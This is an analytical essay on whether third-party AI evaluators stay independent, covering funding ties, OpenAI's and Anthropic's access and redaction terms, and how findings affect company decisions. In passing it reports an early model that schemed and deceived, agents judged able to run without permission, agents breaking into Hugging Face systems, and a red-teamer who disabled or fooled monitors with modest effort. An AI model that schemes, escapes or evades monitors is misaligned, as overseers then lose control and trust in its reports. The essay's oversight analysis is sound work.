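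Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main charitable funder of AI safety work, and its principal funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees once held prominent jobs at Coefficient. Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts that support at about $1.5 million in 2022. If Gyges is right about the RAND money, METR has since received several times as much from Coefficient indirectly.

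Gyges admits that he can't prove the tacit understanding. RAND had its own reasons to support METR, since the two had already worked together on Project Canary, an effort to detect dangerous abilities in AI models. Even if Coefficient wanted METR to have the money, that wouldn't mean anyone wanted METR to go easy on Anthropic. For the money to bias a result, a METR researcher would have to soften a finding to please investors separated from METR by two donors. The personal ties are a bigger worry because the people involved know each other directly.

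Gyges also accuses Amodei of a malicious lie for comparing METR to a bank regulator, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. He offers no evidence about what Amodei believed. METR had already published its statement that it was not an auditor, though not in response to Amodei. METR's small staff mainly limits its capacity, but it could also make bias worse. If only a handful of people can do the work, they will deal with the same Anthropic employees year after year.

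### Bak-Coleman's network

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar case against a whole group of evaluators. Bak-Coleman charted the links that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum have with AI companies and with charities connected to effective altruism. He used AI extensively to make the chart and asked readers to report any errors. He found that, with some exceptions, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities support the evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

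One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Ties between evaluators could matter because the Forum's letter called for each AI company to host several organisations, partly so that they could disagree with each other. Organisations that share advisers and donors may be slower to do so.

Another example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. He has worked for OpenAI, for CSET, and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. These jobs are a poor guide to his sympathies, since in 2025 he helped to organise an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional business. A chart of connections does not show the difference between former employees who campaign against a company and those who remain friendly with it.

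Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point because he objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever any individual intends. He uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. He then asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators' money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

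Most people would probably trust those evaluators less, so the comparison works as an argument about appearances. It is less helpful for predicting which way the evaluators would lean. An oil company's charity would presumably like to hear that oil is safe, but many donors who fund AI evaluators think that AI could kill everyone, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding nothing alarming. Bak-Coleman dismisses such fears as "crank claims", so he has as much reason to suspect these evaluators of exaggeration as of leniency.

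### What happened in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects results. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that assesses medical research. They combined the findings of 75 papers, most of which compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

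Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. If 50 out of every 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, and it can leave unwelcome trials unpublished. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. The review can't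 fully separate these explanations because sponsorship wasn't assigned at random.

The closest parallel in AI is a paid red team whose results appear in a system card. The company chooses the model, the dangers to look for and the results to publish, much as a drug company makes similar choices about its trials. The red team also has more freedom than drug researchers, who normally have to state in advance what they will measure. But the 27% figure does not show how large any bias in AI testing is. It is also weaker evidence about METR, which takes no fee, and Transluce, whose donors do not commission its evaluations, than about paid red teams.

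### Experiments with auditors and expert witnesses

Research on financial auditors helps explain how honest people can become biased. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that auditors gradually come to see the accounts as the client does, through a long series of small judgements that each seem defensible, and that they rarely decide to be corrupt. The paper is mainly theoretical, though some of its authors had also been involved in experiments.

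*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes two experiments. In the first, students read the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then asked for a private estimate of the company's true value and offered a reward for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did, which suggests that they believed their figures.

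In the second experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were reading had hired them, and the other half imagined that a different company had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. The client was imaginary, so it had not paid the auditors and they had never met anyone from it.

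In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous the same offenders were. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is substantial, but the differences were smaller for other offenders and measures.

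Because these researchers decided who worked for whom, their results are better evidence of cause and effect than the medical review. The results apply quite well to AI testing when a tester has to interpret something ambiguous, but they matter much less when a tester finds a jailbreak that others can repeat. None of the studies tested the effects of friendship or a donor's shares, and an unpaid evaluator may not feel that it is on the company's side.

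Bazerman and colleagues also warned that people are more biased when they endorse someone else's judgement than when they form their own. This is relevant to METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. An evaluator in that position, like an auditor, spends much of its time deciding whether the company's account is reasonable.

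### The evidence from AI testing itself

There appears to be no comparable study of AI evaluations. Researchers could give the same model to sponsored and unsponsored testers and count the flaws each group found, but the result would be hard to interpret. Testers with ties to a company usually also have better access, so they might report more flaws even if they were biased in its favour. A fairer experiment would give all testers the same access and vary only who they thought was paying. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, did something similar by changing how they were chosen and paid.

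The most direct evidence so far is an evaluator's description of its own behaviour. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design and some smaller judgements, such as which redactions to challenge. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

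Leaving out a weak and unimportant claim is normally good editing, but it is bias if the evaluator would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company. METR does not say whether it applied the same standard to both. It had taken no fee from any of the four companies, but it still wanted to stay on good terms with them.

METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering main one. It found that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission, though not to make such an operation hard to shut down. If the relationships softened the report, they seem to have softened its details. Readers can't check this, because they haven't seen the claims METR left out.

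## Who controls access and publication

METR says it let its working relationships influence some small judgements about companies that had paid it nothing, but whose access it stood to lose. In November 2026 the public learned a good deal about how OpenAI and Anthropic control access and publication, from OpenAI's agreements with four assessors and METR's investigation of Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to

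The pilots OpenAI announced in November give much less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, and they differ from each other. The table combines what Transluce and Apollo Research published about their own terms with OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' inner workings | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
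| Length | Four months | Unknown | Unknown | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers, number unknown | Unknown | Number unknown |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
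| Payment | Unknown | Unknown | METR's general policy is to refuse fees | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who approves staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
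| Results about internal-only models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Transluce may not publish them |
| Disputes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The pilots may be more alike than the table suggests, because OpenAI also announced general protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts and timing publication.

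Goodfire's pilot is the least like an independent assessment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its separation from OpenAI, but it may get another such offer.

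METR has more freedom, but only within one training run. It sets its own priorities and can repeat and refine its experiments. OpenAI chose an important run, its largest so far. The two have also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Apollo's pilot addresses four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

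These claims, like any claim that a model lacks a flaw, are much easier to refute than to support. To support the third claim, Apollo would need to see a large and representative share of what OpenAI's models had done inside the company. Limited access therefore weakens reassuring conclusions the most. An assessor that sees only a little and finds nothing should say that it couldn't tell whether the flaw was there.

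### How far the pilots fall short

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

The objection is serious because an assessor has to know that something exists before asking for it. An employee may learn of a troubling experiment in a Slack channel or at lunch, but an assessor with a list of approved documents and people probably won't. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but its requests will depend on what its staff have already learned.

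Transluce doesn't dispute the criticism. It told readers before the work began that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It still expects to see information that outside evaluators have generally not had. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the arrangement, saying the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a small trial is reasonable when a mistake could expose the company's most valuable secrets. But Altman chose to describe the access as employee-like, and his promise did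 not mention a trial.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises to the US government, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge, but hoped the pilots would lead up to it. If the 2027 assessment is no broader than the pilot, that will support his concern.

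Apollo's position is awkward because Apollo Research argued in late September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then accepted considerably less in November. It later complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, thought Apollo might now be unable to reach a definite finding. They had criticised the pilots from the start, so they were hardly neutral, but their reasoning follows from the wording of the four claims. Evidence from one part of one model's training can't support a claim about how models behave in everyday use.

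### What employees may tell an assessor

OpenAI has a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

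Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks of a training run. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records if OpenAI has shared the records for those weeks. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, but readers won't learn about the monitor.

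This rule has a fair justification, because the engineer may be wrong or may not know that another monitor was running, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before strangers read it. But the rule puts the engineer at some risk. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI can infer from a request to confirm the story that one of them has been talking. An engineer who foresees this may not mention the monitor at all.

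In October 2026, a dispute arose over how freely employees should be able to talk to an evaluator, because OpenAI had dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR.

A company has a reasonable case for enforcing its rules. Employees agree to keep its secrets, and METR's good intentions don't entitle any individual to decide what METR should have. A company that couldn't rely on its staff to use the agreed channels might also give evaluators less access in future. But evaluators depend on staff to tell them what to look for, and a dismissal warns everyone who remains, so even employees with permission to talk may become more careful.

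The strength of OpenAI's case depends on what the researchers shared, whether the accusation was accurate, and whether they had first tried to raise a concern through approved channels. The case would be strong if someone carelessly passed on a training method, but much weaker if someone had shown METR evidence of a danger that the company was concealing. In either case, an evaluator needs a way to hear from employees without their managers learning who spoke.

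### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic allowed METR to study how much AI is speeding up AI development, which outsiders can hardly investigate. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models, so this was not red-teaming. But METR also tests Anthropic's models and safeguards, and the same question of who decides what the public may read arises there.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. On METR's usual terms, they accepted free tokens but no fee, and they used the tokens mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a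 colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other analyses, including some with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates between 1.1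 and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other influences probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Someone who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a computer to run it.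 METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

News organisations reported the main finding the same day. AP (2026) wrote that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close to what METR said, but its estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and much of the support for it was secret.

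### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. It used both rights at the top of the report. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

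METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The omitted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR used the same two rights in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day.

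Without those rights, METR might have had to publish the remaining evidence as if it were complete. Readers would have seen an estimate of "about twice" based on test scores that could support anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and might have concluded that METR was careless. Because of the notice, they know that METR had other reasons for its estimate.

They still can't judge those reasons. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might have settled on 1.5 from the same material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, but notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted. Cotra works at METR but had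 not seen the unredacted version either.

Anthropic left the conclusion in place and redacted the support for it. This doesn't look like an attempt to hide bad news, because a company worried mainly about its reputation would have wanted to remove the conclusion instead. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Readers who already distrust METR because of its social ties to Anthropic can't check whether the redacted evidence was as strong as METR thought.

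Anthropic also used its control of access to cancel part of METR's research. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR was able to disclose this. But when a company cancels research, nobody outside the company knows what the public is missing, whereas the evaluator does know when a company only removes a finding.

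### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy on scaling up its models, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

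This argument for secrecy is stronger than the usual appeal to trade secrets. METR was investigating the acceleration because it might be dangerous. If its report had explained which methods produced the biggest gains, rivals could have copied them, and the whole industry might have sped up. Someone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to want those pages kept secret, even if they distrust Anthropic.

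Findings from red-teaming can also help criminals. A report that describes exactly how an AI agent got past a company's monitors could help another model do the same if the report ended up in that model's training data.

The argument that disclosure would help rivals can justify withholding almost anything interesting, because almost any fact about a company's progress might help a competitor a little. Anthropic could redact without METR's agreement, so nobody else decided whether a particular passage was dangerous. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

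The argument also weakens as the secrets age, so a company whose real concern is protecting its lead could agree to publish the redacted passages later. It could also show them sooner to a few people who don't compete with it. Under Transluce's pilot, for example, the board committee will receive the complete findings, although its members belong to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. Mowshowitz also wants the US Congress to see the full version and endorses a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let elected officials read the evidence without giving it to rivals, if the officials kept it confidential.

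### How access can soften a report

Bot Mutiny reports that METR admitted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This risk can influence an evaluator even if nobody at a company makes a threat.

Suppose an evaluator sends a company a draft, and the company deletes twelve passages. The evaluator thinks five of the deletions are unjustified, but arguing about all five could take weeks and annoy the people who will decide whether it can return next year. So it contests the two most important deletions, and the company restores both passages. Everyone has behaved politely and the evaluator can defend each of its decisions, but the public never sees three passages that it should have seen.

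The evaluator may have made those concessions for unselfish reasons, since it can't warn anyone about next year's models if it loses access. This makes the pressure harder to resist than a fee, because someone who can feel honest turning down a fee may feel irresponsible giving up access over a minor deletion.

Softening can also begin before drafting. An evaluator that expects a refusal may not ask for a document, or may ask for something the company will find easier to give. Transluce's plan to report declined requests should discourage unreasonable refusals, but requests that its staff decided not to make would be harder to report.

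The wording of an agreement affects how much courage an evaluator needs. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote private reports for the four companies, obtained their approval for any non-public information it wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public version. Under a redaction right, an evaluator can instead write the strongest draft it believes in, and the company has to find and remove what it wants withheld.

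A company can get milder reports by choosing which evaluators to invite back, without changing how any of them behaves. Suppose ten organisations are equally competent but some write more bluntly. If the company invites back the five most tactful, its later reports will be milder, although every evaluator is as honest as before. Someone studying a single report or evaluator wouldn't notice.

Evaluators have some power too. Few organisations can do this work, and a company that has publicly promised to admit evaluators would find it embarrassing to expel a well-known one. An evaluator that never complained would also lose the credibility that makes it worth inviting. Apollo's complaint and METR's notice about the redactions suggest that neither was too afraid to speak up.

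But METR could publish its notice because its agreement allowed it to. Criticising a company in ways the agreement expressly permits is much safer than asking for a better agreement next time. Such criticism is also easier for METR, which several companies want to work with, than for a new organisation hoping for its first invitation.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose that 20% of new models have a certain serious flaw. Testers find the flaw in 70% of the models that have it, and they never raise a false alarm. The company sometimes removes the finding, and the published report then looks just like one from testers who found nothing. How worried should a reader of a clean report be?

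In an example with 1,000 models, 200 have the flaw. The testers find it in 140 and miss it in 60. If companies publish 90% of these findings, they publish 126 and hide 14. The public then sees 874 clean reports: 800 for models without the flaw, 60 for models whose flaw the testers missed, and 14 for models whose flaw the company hid. So 74 of the 874 models with clean reports, about 8%, have the flaw.

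| Share of bad news published | Clean reports | Models with the flaw among them | Chance of the flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 860 | 60 | 7% |
| 90% | 874 | 74 | 8% |
| 50% | 930 | 130 | 14% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If companies publish only half of the bad news, the chance is 14%, and a clean report has removed less than a third of the original worry. If they publish none of it, every report is clean and readers learn nothing. In general, where *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test, *d* is the chance that testers find it and *q* is the chance that the company publishes what they find:

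*chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − dq) ÷ [p(1 − dq) + (1 − p)]*

The chance that a flaw becomes public is the chance that the evaluator finds it multiplied by the chance that it is then published, so finding flaws and being able to publish them are each of little use without the other. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds 90% of flaws but the company publishes only half of them. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is still 12%. If an outsider finds only 50% of flaws but publishes all of them, a clean report lowers that chance to 11%, which gives the public slightly better information.

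These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Readers also get a smaller share of the bad news when testers choose the milder word in a borderline case or decide not to contest a deletion, so a company could have this effect without suppressing half of its bad news.

The calculation changes if readers can tell when the company has withheld a report. Suppose the company can block a report but can't make a bad one look clean. A clean report then means the same as it would under full publication, and a system with a clean report has a 7% chance of a flaw however often the company suppresses bad ones. A missing report would be alarming, since companies in this example withhold only bad reports.

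A right to mention redactions gives readers the same sort of warning. The warning is less clear than in the example because companies also redact harmless trade secrets. If they did so in nearly every report, readers would soon ignore the notices. A notice is more useful when it identifies the conclusions that depended on the missing material, as METR's does.

This evidence covers only what the public learns. An evaluator whose finding is never published has still reported it to the company, which may then fix the model.

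## Whether the findings change what companies do

A company that receives a tester's finding can publish it, repair the flaw, delay a release, or correct something it has told the public. A delay is the best evidence that a company takes its tests seriously, because it can cost the company a lot of revenue, while a correction is only mildly embarrassing and a repair may take an afternoon.

A change that follows a test may have had another cause. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's findings may have contributed to the fix, but Anthropic's own staff had also seen related problems in early versions and traced some of them to a dataset accidentally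 left out of training, so they might well have fixed the model without Apollo.

The link is clearer when a company makes a specific repair soon after an outsider reports a flaw it didn't know about. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of that computer and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed both within one business day. OpenAI probably would not have made those repairs then without the report. But OpenAI chose to publish this account, and companies have less reason to publicise reports they ignored.

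### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models and has let METR review several of these reports, so readers can compare METR's criticisms with what Anthropic published next. METR wrote two reviews of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, because Anthropic revised the report while METR was reading it (METR, 2026).

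In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", that the sample was small, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

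METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and published a second review that accounted for the expected changes. It advised readers to use its first review, which described the report as Anthropic had originally written it. This was sensible because if a reviewer drops its criticisms once the company has addressed them, readers see a sound report and never learn how many mistakes the company made without help.

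METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. By August, Anthropic's private risk report included such indicators, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy. METR's advice may have contributed to both, but Anthropic's models were improving quickly and its staff had their own reasons to want better measurements.

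### The October review

In the August report, Anthropic assessed the models it had by 15 July 2026 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In February, Anthropic had rated the same risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

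Anthropic's reasons for its rating included that the models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed and were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

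Readers who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of this. If the models are safe because they aren't capable enough to do much damage, that reassurance won't apply to more capable ones. Evidence that the models had no harmful aims would have been more useful for judging the next model.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but the review was published without redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method after hearing Anthropic's comments. This is evidence against the claim that companies suppress whatever embarrasses them, but METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so a more critical review would be a harder test. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not work under the broader access terms that Anthropic later announced.

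The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after Anthropic assessed its models. By then Anthropic had issued a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR's findings could improve the next risk report, but they came too late to affect decisions about the models they described.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its November review of the August report's section on automated research, METR disagreed with what Anthropic had told the public. The dispute is over a threshold that serves as an early warning in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' overall abilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

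| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public report | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private report | The central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but the true figure might plausibly exceed 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's filing for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
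| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The public and private versions are consistent, since a central estimate just under 2 is "not yet" 2, and Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public sentence could as easily have imagined 1.3, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

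The precise wording mattered because the threshold was a twofold speedup. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public version to investors, who learned that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was going twice as fast. They learned how close the private estimate was only when METR disclosed it nearly twelve weeks later. METR could do so because it had read both versions, which is a good argument for giving evaluators inside access, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's own estimate.

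Anthropic may have hidden the number to protect its reputation, since a company known for caution may not want to announce that it has crossed its own warning line. But investors might have welcomed the news, and Anthropic may have chosen the wording simply to avoid claiming too much from uncertain data.

In its statement of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. This reasoning meant that Anthropic did not have to accept METR's suggestion that it had plausibly crossed the threshold in July, even though the statement looks like a concession to METR.

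Anthropic's public estimates of the speed-up had been rising before METR published anything. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic gave a figure of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that as of 2 November Anthropic still had not judged any current model to exceed the threshold. METR had finished its work four days before that filing, and Anthropic had a right to redact the result, so it had probably seen a draft. Securities law also gives companies a strong reason to correct statements that could mislead investors. METR probably influenced the timing or the wording, but new data and legal advice could also explain the change.

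Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR itself said only that this was plausible for July. One reason for caution is that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. A model could get better at programming problems with clear answers twice as fast as before without improving that quickly at deciding which experiments are worth running.

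### A warning in May and a break-in in July

METR warned in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

This was an adverse finding about four companies at once, all of which had agreed to take part. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies that cared only about appearances could easily have avoided this by declining the invitation.

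In METR's most detailed test, METR researcher David Rein spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found that agents had very broad permissions, some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and some monitors were trivial to trick. METR (2026) reported that he disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. METR thought the same attack would be very hard for current models because they do much of their planning in written reasoning that monitors can read.

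Anthropic learned from this finding which flaws to repair and that it was relying heavily on being able to read its models' reasoning. METR planned a second round of tests at the companies. If Rein or a colleague tried the same attacks again, METR could report which still worked. That would be much better evidence of change than a company's assurance that it had taken the findings seriously.

The Hugging Face break-in came two months after the report. OpenAI had taken part in the METR exercise, so it had been warned that its agents might act without permission. Whatever it had changed by July did not prevent the break-in. This does not show that OpenAI ignored the warning, because it may have been partway through improving its safeguards, and escaping a test is not the same as setting up a lasting rogue deployment.

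The investigation by METR and Redwood Research gave the public an account of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Without it, people would have depended mainly on OpenAI, which had caused the incident, and Hugging Face, which could see what the agents did to its systems but not their reasoning. Amodei's use of the findings suggests that an investigation can influence a rival company as well as the one investigated.

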